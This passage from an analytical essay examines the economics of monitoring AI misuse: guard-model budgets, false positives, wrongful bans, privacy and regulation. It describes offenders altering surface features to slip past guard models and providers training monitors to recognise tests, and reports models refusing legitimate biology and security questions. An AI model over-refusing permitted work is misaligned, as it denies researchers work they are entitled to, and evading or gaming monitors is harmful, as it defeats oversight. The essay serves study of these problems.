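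A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how these outcomes arise. An offender gains $1,000 a week from each version until the provider recognizes it and imposes a $1,000 penalty. A new version costs $3,000 and works immediately. The first version pays off if the provider takes more than one week on average to recognize it. Each redesign pays off only if recognition takes more than four weeks on average, because the gains must cover both the $3,000 cost and the next $1,000 penalty.

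| Average time to recognition | What the offender does | Penalties per year | Weeks of harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 2.6 | 52 |
| 10 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 5.2 | 52 |
| 5 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 10.4 | 52 |
| 3 weeks | Stops after one penalty | 1 | 3 |
| Half a week | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Going from 20 weeks to five quadruples the number of cases and prevents no harm, while going from five to three prevents almost all of it. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where AI monitoring can end the redesign cycle only if investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may increase the workload without reducing total harm. The problem gets worse if people have to review every flag.

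The threshold rises if the offender can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, if the cost of a new version falls from $3,000 to $1,000, the provider has to recognize each version within two weeks. A provider that takes three weeks was fast enough at the old cost, but now faces harm all year. Weak bans shorten the time limit further. If the penalty and the redesign each cost $50, the provider has to recognize each version within about 17 hours.

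In practice, partial monitoring would do some good, because redesign takes time. If the offender needs a week to produce each new version, recognizing each one in five weeks instead of ten reduces the share of time they are active from 91% to 83%. But the provider then handles almost twice as many cases.

These results favor spending on speed. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that uses the same framework, argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns to recognize new patterns of conduct, and extends the argument to phishing and investment scams. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is easy to update, which may justify some of its large compute bill. A provider that can't get past the threshold might do better to save the money, or to spend it on making adaptation harder for offenders.

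### When detection increases use

Detection can even lead people to do more of what the enforcer wants to discourage. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies tools that schools and conferences use to identify AI-written text. Its model covers writers who may use AI and an enforcer who is not the AI provider, but it applies to any detector that people can adapt to.

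Each writer in the model chooses how much of a text to have an AI write and how much to revise the result. The detector measures one attribute, such as the frequency of stock phrases, and flags the text if it is too high. A writer whose own prose contains enough stock phrases to be flagged has to revise the text whether or not an AI wrote it. Revision removes the main drawback of the AI's prose and keeps its advantages, such as more interesting arguments, so the writer may use AI more than without the detector. This can happen no matter how severe the penalty is.

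Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that detection never increases anyone's use of AI if at least one of three conditions holds:

- People can't revise their output to avoid detection.
- The quality of the output rises, or at least doesn't fall, with the attribute that the detector measures.
- Reducing the attribute by one more step costs at least as much for a text that started with more of it.

The first condition describes a detector that nobody can evade, and current detectors fall short of that. The third, on the mixed partial derivative of the revision cost, is hard for an enforcer to control. The second is the most useful for guard models. If a guard model reacts to surface features, such as particular words, an offender can change them and keep everything useful in the answer. An offender can avoid a guard model that reacts to the details that make an answer harmful only by giving up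 what they wanted.

Even when one of these conditions holds, detection can lower the quality of what people write, but it never raises the attribute that the detector measures. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this effect in computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025. Many more style words rose and then fell in frequency in 2022–2025 than in earlier three-year periods. Writers may have been avoiding words that sounded like AI, though newer models may also have used those words less.

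In the model, people know exactly where the detector's threshold lies. Most users of an AI service don't, so they would adapt less precisely, at least at first.

### When displacement is still a gain

Displacement reduces the value of monitoring but doesn't always eliminate it. Suppose a share s of the offenders whom a provider stops or deters carry on elsewhere and do r times as much harm there. Preventing $1 of harm on the provider's service then reduces total harm by only 1 − sr dollars.

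The earlier worked budget assumed a $50 ban and guard models that avert 80% of a detected campaign's harm, and the best monitoring budget was 2.7% of serving compute. If half of the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the best budget falls only to 2.1%. If 90% reappears, it falls to 0.5%, and above about 94%, it is zero. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that moderate displacement is a weak argument against monitoring, because the first units of compute spent on it prevent so much harm.

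Displacing offenders yields the clearest gain when the model they switch to can't do the job. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. An attacker who has to use it may fail at a step that a stronger model would have completed. The comparison is less reassuring in biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions than those of US models.

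A delay can also be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A four-month delay may prevent all the harm from a software flaw that takes three months to repair, but it prevents only four months of spam. The time available is uncertain. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models in April 2026, and cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

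Displacement can also increase harm, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model. Suppose a campaign would do $2,000 of harm, and the provider has a 90% chance of detecting it and averting 80% of that harm. If the offender tries it on the monitored service and then gives up, the expected harm is $560. If fear of a ban drives the same offender to an open model that does half as much damage, the harm is $1,000. In this example, deterrence is better than blocking only if the open model would do less than 28% of the original harm, or if a blocked offender would switch to the open model anyway.

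The provider also loses the evidence it could have used to warn victims or refer the worst cases to the police.

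## False positives, wrongful bans and human review

The worked budget assumed that guard models never flag innocent people. In practice, most of the people they flag may be innocent, because harmful exchanges are rare.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges and one in a million is harmful. The guard model catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It raises 900 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones, so only 0.18% of its flags are correct.

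Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the guard model caught all 1,000, only 0.20% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 1.1 million.

Each additional guard model adds false positives. If a provider ran 20 classifiers and each independently flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges, together they would flag about 1% of them, or ten million out of a billion.

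The provider can send flagged exchanges to a better monitor. If that monitor clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, 5,000 false flags and 810 correct ones remain, so 14% of the remaining flags are correct. A third check of the same quality would raise that share to 94%. But this works only if the monitors make different mistakes, and a question about growing viruses in a laboratory might look suspicious to all three.

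The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a real search for rare misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms used its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

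Knowing who had written the messages and why was enough to explain 95% of the flags without anyone reading the transcripts. A provider usually knows much less about its customers, so it would have to read far more of the flagged transcripts or leave those flags unresolved.

### How mistakes affect deterrence

People deciding whether to break a rule compare what happens if they do with what happens if they don't. If the provider also bans people who follow the rules, following them becomes less attractive.

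Polinsky and Shavell add two kinds of error to their model. An offender whom the enforcer has detected escapes punishment by mistake with probability ε_A. An innocent person who comes under the same scrutiny gets punished with probability ε_C. A risk-neutral person then offends if

g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf

If the probability of detection p is 10% and the penalty f is $1,000, the expected penalty without errors is $100. If 20% of detected offenders escape punishment and the enforcer punishes 10% of the innocent people it scrutinizes, offending adds only $70 to a person's expected penalty, which is then compared with the gain g. Each percentage point of either error reduces deterrence by the same amount.

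Errors can make the best monitoring budget larger or smaller, because the enforcer needs more detection to reach the same deterrence, but each extra point of detection adds only 70% as much deterrence as it would without errors. Polinsky and Shavell point out that spending on accuracy can itself increase deterrence.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does when people are risk averse. In their model, a punished thief keeps the loot, so the same fine hurts an innocent person more because they have less money. In two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from each other under various error rates. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and punishing the innocent weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility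 gain from stealing constant, so participants seem to have responded to the risk rather than to the injustice. Risk aversion probably matters little when a user risks losing a $50 account, but it could matter for a company that depends on its account.

For most AI users, Polinsky and Shavell's formula may overstate how much wrongful bans weaken deterrence. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, observes that someone who commits a crime can still be convicted of someone else's. Similarly, a fraudster who also uses the account for ordinary work can still be banned because of a false flag on that work. If w is the chance of a wrongful ban and p is the chance of a ban for the fraud, committing the fraud raises the total chance of a ban by p(1 − w). With p at 10% and w at 1%, the increase is 9.9 percentage points, compared with 10 if there were no false flags. Garoupa and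 Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence in general, as false flags do slightly in this example.

Wrongful bans weaken deterrence much more when legitimate work resembles misuse. If a virologist has a 30% chance of being banned when doing legitimate research and a 40% chance when misusing the model, misuse raises the risk by only 10 percentage points.

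That virologist might also give up the research, or at least stop using AI for it. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, models this effect. Some people have an opportunity to do something harmful and others to do something useful that looks similar. Accepting weaker evidence deters more of both. At the best threshold, a small further relaxation would satisfy

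(h − b_H) × harmful acts deterred = b_B × useful acts deterred

Here h is the harm, b_H is the gain to an offender who is about to give up, and b_B is the benefit of a useful act that someone is about to abandon. Suppose a lower threshold would deter ten more campaigns, each with a net harm of $950, but also 200 legitimate research projects worth $100 each. It would prevent $9,500 of net harm and destroy $20,000 of value. The loss could be larger, since other people may benefit from the research too.

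Kaplow shows that requiring guilt to be more likely than not is generally the wrong test, because it doesn't account for how harmful the act is. He also finds that a lower standard of proof and more enforcement can substitute for each other. A provider can detect more misuse by buying more compute or by flagging on less evidence. Flagging on less evidence looks cheaper in the provider's accounts because much of the harm falls on honest users.

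### When to block, warn or ban

Let q be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the provider knows about it. Acting prevents harm M if the case is harmful, and costs A if it is harmless. The provider should act if qM is greater than (1 − q)A, which means

q > A/(A + M)

The right threshold therefore depends on the response. These figures are illustrative.

| Response | Cost if the case is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Act if q is above |
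|---|---|---|---|
| Block one reply | $0.50 | $500 | 0.1% |
| Send a warning | $5 | $50 | 9% |
| Ban a paying professional | $3,000 | $2,000 | 60% |

A flag in the billion-exchange example has a 0.18% chance of being correct. That is high enough to justify blocking the reply but far too low to justify a warning or a ban. It may therefore be reasonable to run a guard model even if almost all its flags are wrong, as long as nobody loses an account over a single flag.

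Additional evidence can raise q quickly. The guard model is 1,800 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.05%). If a second, independent guard model with the same accuracy also flags the exchange, the two flags together raise the odds that it is harmful from one in a million to about three to one, or 76%. Two flags from the same guard model are weaker evidence, because a toxicologist whose harmless question triggers it once will probably trigger it again the next day for the same reason.

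When the possible harm is very large, a provider should block even answers that are very unlikely to be harmful. If blocking a harmful biology answer would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and a mistaken block costs 50 cents, the provider should block any answer with more than a one-in-two-million chance of being harmful. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It accepted many false positives because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its classifiers still have a "safety margin" of blocked content that is very likely benign.

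But a mistaken block can cost a professional biologist far more than 50 cents. If it wastes $500 of work, the threshold rises to about one in 2,000. A provider that can recognize professionals should therefore apply a different threshold to them.

Kaplow criticizes models that treat the costs of false positives and false negatives as constants, because both change as people respond to enforcement. For example, a provider that has driven most biologists away will get few complaints from them, which could make its threshold look less harmful than it is.

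Mistakes also affect the best total budget for monitoring. In the earlier worked example, with a $50 ban and guard models that avert 80% of a detected campaign's harm, that budget was 2.7% of serving compute. If each additional 1% of serving compute spent on monitoring also leads the provider to ban 333 innocent professionals, at a total cost to them of $1 million, the real price of monitoring doubles and the best budget falls to 2.1%. If each additional 1% instead reduces the cost of mistakes by $500,000, the best budget rises to 3.4%.

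### What the ban figures show

The table combines the half-yearly figures that Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
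| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse decisions. The number of appeals per ban stayed roughly steady, which suggests that many of the additional bans affected people who wanted their accounts back. If the increase had come mainly from automated sign-ups, that number might have fallen, since there is little reason to appeal a bot's ban, although someone running thousands of accounts could automate the appeals too.

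The overturned bans come to 0.37% of all bans in that period. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. An innocent person with a free account may find it easier to open another account or switch to a competitor than to appeal. Reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban, or reverse a correct one to give someone a second chance. Some appeals presumably concern bans from an earlier period.

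If every banned user had appealed and succeeded at the same 10.6% rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 1.2 million bans instead of 42,000. That probably overestimates the number of wrongful bans, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. The published figures can't narrow the range much further. Anthropic could narrow it by having staff review 1,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If about 2% were mistaken, the review would measure the rate to within about one percentage point.

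Some of the apparent growth in bans could come from a wider definition. The two 2025 reports mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the two 2026 reports also cover the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Such a ban could be correct under a company's regional rules even if the user never asked for anything dangerous.

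### Biologists and security researchers

False positives are concentrated in a few professions whose everyday work resembles misuse.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a small test. They asked several models to research how a soap-like compound helps remove human cells from clinical samples before genetic sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, gave Opus 5's answer 75%. Two open models scored 85% at their highest settings, one of them for five cents.

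We can't infer from a single question how often Opus 5.5 refuses legitimate work. But this refusal prevented no harm, since the question was legitimate and anyone could get a good answer elsewhere.

Users make similar complaints about OpenAI in a forum thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan writes that the safeguards blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. A diabetes researcher complains that a secondary check slows down every reply, so a cascade can delay users even when it clears a false flag. These accounts are unverified, and users without problems rarely post.

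Several of these users couldn't get trusted access because they pay for their own accounts, and OpenAI's special access program for the life sciences is for select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. An immunology student in the thread suggests a yearly check of individuals' identities, training and publications. Each check would take reviewers time but could prevent a year of false flags.

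Security researchers face the same problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards in its programming tool will intervene about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. The model still passes other work that defenders do, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), to a less capable model. Anthropic runs verification programs for security and life-science professionals, but when Fable 5.1 launched, the company offered Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, only to a set of US organizations.

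A ban does more damage than a blocked reply. McPhillips reports for CNN that Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts involving potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five case studies, after which the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic closed the accounts as a precaution, although it found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its models to do harm and the work may have been beneficial.

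The threshold formula can justify such bans. If a ban would prevent $10 million of expected harm from a guilty laboratory and cost an innocent one $100,000, the provider should be willing to ban up to 100 innocent laboratories for each guilty one. Few people would call that fair, and the innocent ones would get no compensation. A temporary suspension while the laboratory explains its work would cost an innocent laboratory much less and still stop the research from using the model. The case for banning these users was stronger than the formula implies, because Anthropic says they had also got around its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work.

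### Reviewers as a second budget

A guard model can block a reply without human help, but bans and police referrals usually need someone to read the case. Reviewers are expensive compared with compute.

If each of the 500,900 flags in the billion-exchange example takes five minutes to review, the provider needs about 41,700 hours of labor, or a year's work from 23 people. At $40 an hour, this costs $1.7 million, or about $1,860 for each harmful exchange found. Screening all billion exchanges at a hundredth of a cent each would cost $100,000.

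Now suppose the provider can review only K of its F flags and chooses them at random. If the guard model catches a share r of harmful exchanges, the share that reviewers actually confirm is

r × K/F

With room for 5,000 reviews, the provider could improve its system in several ways.

| Change | Flags | Reviews | Harmful exchanges confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,900 | 5,000 | 9 |
| Guard model catches 95% instead of 90% | 500,950 | 5,000 | 9.5 |
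| Twice as many reviewers | 500,900 | 10,000 | 18 |
| False-positive rate falls from 0.05% to 0.005% | 50,900 | 5,000 | 88 |

Reviewers here have no time to read more flags, so using compute to catch more harmful exchanges achieves almost nothing. Removing false flags is a very valuable use of compute because it saves reviewers' time. In practice, reviewers would start with the highest scores and find more than nine harmful exchanges, but they would still miss those that look ordinary. The shortage of reviewer time also increases the risk of the congestion that Jin and colleagues found, in which more monitoring creates more cases without reducing harm.

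Anthropic uses automated filtering to save reviewers' time when it monitors its own AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, describes a second stage that removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. A small team could read that many carefully. According to the commentary, the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use, so a short queue doesn't prove there is little to find.

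Bans create more work because users appeal. If each of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 took ten minutes, Anthropic would have needed about 74 full-time reviewers to handle them. If the same people handle appeals and new flags, banning more readily leaves them less time to check whether the next bans are correct.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that business customers that receive their own flags from Anthropic need reviewers too. A firm knows its employees and can quickly recognize when a flagged request came from its own security team. But a small company may have nobody qualified to judge a question about toxins, and a manager might be reluctant to investigate a profitable colleague.

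### Privacy

Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, even if nobody accuses them of anything. An automated check that discards the text immediately is a fairly small intrusion. Linking exchanges into campaigns requires the provider to store them, and under human review a stranger may read about someone's illness, marriage or legal trouble.

In the billion-exchange example, staff who reviewed every flag would read about 500,000 harmless exchanges. If the user's loss from each reading were valued at $2, the total would be $1 million, or about $1,100 for each harmful exchange found. The loss would be greater if reviewers also read the surrounding conversation, as they often must to avoid mistakes.

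Business customers have objected even to having their data stored. Anthropic revised its 30-day retention rule in September 2026 after they complained, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule had made it difficult for firms to use the models with sensitive information. In August 2026, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

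Deleting the text protects privacy but can make errors harder to correct. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results. If an account has a dozen flags and the text is gone, a reviewer can see that the guard model flagged something but can't check whether the flags were correct. The provider must then act on the number of flags alone or ignore them, and a wrongly banned customer has to rely on their own records to appeal.

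Stored text also lets a provider look for misuse that it missed. In the contractor case, the setting that turned off the biology filters also stopped Anthropic from recording flags, and the company could investigate afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. A reasonable compromise might be to delete unflagged conversations after a short period and keep flagged ones until the review and any appeal are over, though this would not have helped in the contractor case because the system recorded no flags.

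## Whose costs and harms the provider counts

The monitoring budgets calculated so far are optimal for society, but a private company decides how much to spend. The company pays for all the compute and bears only part of the harm.

### Two conditions for one budget

Let B be the harm to outsiders that the next dollar of monitoring prevents. Let N be what that dollar costs honest users through false flags, wrongful bans and lost privacy. Society gains from spending it if

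B > 1 + N

This extends Polinsky and Shavell's condition for the best budget to cover blocking and mistakes. The provider counts different things. It loses profit K when annoyed customers leave, and it bears a share s of the harm to outsiders, through lawsuits, lost business and new regulation. It gains from spending the same dollar only if

sB > 1 + K

Wrongful bans can cost users much more than they cost the provider. In the earlier example with a $50 ban and blocking, each additional 1% of serving compute costs $1 million, and wrongful bans cost 333 professionals another $1 million. If the provider loses $500 of profit on each of them, the bans cost it only about $167,000. All these figures are illustrative.

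| What the decision counts | Best monitoring budget |
|---|---|
| All harm to outsiders and all losses to honest users | 2.1% |
| All harm to outsiders, but only the provider's own lost profit | 2.6% |
| 10% of the harm to outsiders, and only the provider's own lost profit | 0.3% |

A provider monitors too much if it ignores what banned users lose, and too little if it ignores harm to outsiders. In this analysis, ignoring harm to outsiders matters far more. If the provider bears less than about 7% of the harm, its best choice is to buy no monitoring.

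Displacement has the opposite effect. When a fraudster moves to a rival's model, the first provider no longer bears the harm, so it counts that harm as prevented even though the victims still lose their money.

### Harms that embarrass and harms that nobody traces

The share s varies widely between kinds of misuse. Suppose two kinds each match the worked example. One produces headlines that name the company, which then loses five dollars for every dollar the victims lose. The other consists of small frauds whose victims never learn that AI was involved, so the company loses only one cent for every dollar they lose.

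The provider would spend 4.2% of serving compute on monitoring for harms that embarrass it and nothing on monitoring for fraud, although 2.1% on each would be best for society. The excess monitoring would cost society about $2.5 million a year. The missing monitoring would cost more, about $10.1 million, because the first units of compute prevent most of the harm.

Social media companies seem to behave somewhat like this. Khan and Wright (2022) observe in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* that platforms work hard to remove nudity and death threats, which the press would report widely, but have little incentive to limit disinformation, whose harm falls on society.

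Reputation can also encourage good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. A further problem for monitoring is that recruits and customers can read a company's policy but can't see its detection rate.

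### Private enforcers

In 1974 Becker and George Stigler suggested that private enforcers could catch offenders and keep the fines. William Landes and Richard Posner replied a year later that this might lead to too much enforcement. Becker's heavy fines are meant to save money on detection, but if enforcers keep the fines, heavier fines attract more enforcers and society loses that saving.

An AI provider has the opposite incentive to Landes and Posner's enforcers, because it earns nothing by banning a user and loses a customer. It would resemble them only if it could keep users' forfeited deposits.

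Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for leaving most enforcement to the state when offenders are hard to identify. Private enforcers may waste effort chasing the same offenders, and the state rarely wants private enforcers to use force. Private enforcers also can't capture the full benefit of costly information systems such as fingerprint databases. AI providers have little reason to chase the same offenders, since each sees only its own traffic. But they do share the problem with information systems, because a provider that develops a better guard model or a way to link campaigns also helps rivals who copy it.

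However, the state can't easily take over the work. A fraud victim rarely knows which model the fraudster used, and the police normally can't see the conversation, though the provider can.

### The provider as gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented. A typical gatekeeper is an accountant whose client commits fraud. In Kraakman's analysis, this liability makes sense if ordinary penalties don't deter the offenders and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and offenders must not be able to avoid them.

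This description fits AI providers best when only their newest models have a dangerous capability. Bans are weak penalties, and Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests add only about 1% to compute. The description fits spam much less well because a spammer can switch to a downloaded model.

Liability that depends on what a gatekeeper knows can discourage it from looking for wrongdoing. In the worked example, detecting a campaign averts $1,600 of harm, so a provider that bears 10% of the harm saves $160. If each detected case also costs the provider $200 in reporting work and legal risk, it does better not to look. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls this a "head-in-the-sand" approach and discusses a proposal to counter it by requiring gatekeepers to act on weaker signs of wrongdoing and report to a single regulator.

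US law on child sexual abuse material allows this response. Online services must report the material they find, but de Mello Barreto explains that they don't have to search for it. Meta reports such material from public Facebook feeds but can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could similarly move to models that run on users' devices.

Lawmakers can't simply add a duty to search. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts can treat a private company's search as the government's if the government encouraged it enough. Courts have upheld the reporting law partly because it doesn't require companies to search.

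Gatekeeper rules also give companies power over other people. Rory Van Loo's law article *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators that require firms to inspect third parties and to punish any violations they find. Van Loo sees promise in this for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poorly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority." If a provider were liable for missed misuse but not for wrongful bans, it would have good reason to ban people on weak evidence.

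### Auditing the provider's effort

Khan and Wright model a regulator that wants a social media platform to limit disinformation. The platform's effort e costs it c(e), including lost advertising revenue, and lowers the probability h(e) of a harmful event such as a riot. If the event does damage D, society wants the effort that maximizes

−h(e)D − c(e)

A platform that had to pay D after every harmful event would face exactly this problem and choose the best level of effort. Khan and Wright doubt this would work in practice, because it is hard to prove that a platform caused a riot and nobody knows D beforehand.

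The regulator can instead require a certain effort, audit the platform with probability r, and impose a fine F if it fails. The platform then maximizes

−c(e) − rP(e)F

P(e) is the chance of failing an audit, and it is zero once the platform meets the requirement. A large enough fine makes the platform comply but gives it no reason to do more than the rule requires. If the best budget is 2.1% and the regulator requires 1%, the platform will spend only 1% even if the fine is a billion dollars.

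A fixed rule also becomes less effective as people learn to get around it. The platform could update its own detection, but the regulator lacks the data to update the rule. In a second version of the model, the regulator tightens the requirement after each harmful event. A platform that fears this will do more than the current rule requires.

The regulator then has to threaten to require more than the best level of effort. If it threatened to require exactly the best level, a platform already working at that level would lose nothing when the rule tightened, so it could safely do a little less. The threat works better against recurring harms such as fraud than against a biological attack, because the first attack may already be a catastrophe.

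Khan and Wright also prove that the regulator can't always set the right requirement from the harm alone, even with the platform's own data. It also needs to know what effort costs the platform. AI companies reveal a little of this when they publish how much compute their guard models use, but they rarely publish how many customers they lose to false flags.

The model is not based on data. The conflict of interest may also be milder for AI providers than for platforms. Disinformation attracts the attention that platforms sell to advertisers, while fraudsters are probably a small source of revenue for a chatbot, and its provider has more to lose from annoying honest customers.

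### What current law requires

None of the three best-known sets of rules for advanced AI requires a minimum monitoring budget or detection rate.

| Rules | Main duties that bear on misuse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Keep severe risks acceptable through suitable safeguards, and keep assessing them after release | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
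| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk." Those who sign it commit to continuous risk assessment, which includes monitoring after a model goes on sale. The monitoring is meant to assess the model's risks, which doesn't necessarily require checking every exchange.

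The code comes closest to requiring guard models in its section on safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarizes this section as a duty to adopt safety measures that are appropriate throughout the model's life and keep systemic risks acceptable. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists filtering and continuous monitoring among these measures. A provider of a very capable model would probably struggle to meet this standard without guard models, but the code doesn't specify how much compute to spend on them.

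The main duties in California's law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law doesn't explicitly require them to monitor users, but a company that promises monitoring in its framework violates the law if it breaks that promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

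The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Ordinary spam and fraud fall far below this threshold, so the law does little about the diffuse harms that providers are most likely to neglect.

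The definition excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't escape the law by pointing to a downloadable model that gives the same answer. The reporting duty is narrower and covers harm that has already happened, stolen models that lead to injury, and certain failures of control. A company normally wouldn't have to report a bomb plot that its guard models stopped in time.

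New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes almost the same duties. It gives victims no new right to sue for violations, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that this amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

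The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold. In the worked example, the best monitoring budget is $2.1 million a year, so a provider could save money by skipping the monitoring it had promised and paying one maximum fine. Bad publicity or several violations in a year could eliminate those savings.

### Rules based on compute, detection or harm

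A regulator that wanted more monitoring could set a minimum share of compute, set a minimum detection rate, or make providers pay for harm.

| Rule | What the authorities must establish | How a provider could respond without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute | How much computation the guard models used | Run a needlessly large guard model |
| Minimum detection rate | How many test campaigns the provider caught | Train guard models to recognize the tests |
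| Liability for harm | Who was harmed, how badly, and whether the provider's model contributed | Keep fewer records of misuse |

The compute share is the easiest measure to verify, because providers already record which programs use their chips, but it is the poorest measure of safety. Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025, which added 23.7% to compute, would have met a 10% minimum. Their successor, which adds about 1% and appears to protect at least as well, would not. To comply, Anthropic would have had to use roughly ten times as much compute on monitoring, perhaps for long written reasoning that barely improves detection. A minimum based on OpenAI's peak of 16% would waste even more.

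Samwald and colleagues take the opposite approach in the EU code, which favors recognizing more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety. California and New York do use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but a coverage threshold doesn't reward anyone for using more compute. Verification is part of the appeal of such a threshold, since California's SB 53 requires the state to consider whether outsiders can check who is covered when it reviews the threshold each year.

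A detection requirement comes closer to measuring what matters. Testers could run 100 planted campaigns through ordinary accounts. If the provider detected 90, its true detection probability for campaigns of that kind would probably lie between 83% and 94%. The rule would have to limit false positives, or a provider could pass by flagging almost everyone. Testers would also have to keep changing the planted campaigns, or providers would learn to detect them better than real ones.

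The testers need access and expertise. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, with "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with this access could compare the results of planted campaigns with the provider's own records, if the staff who tune the guard models didn't know which campaigns were tests.

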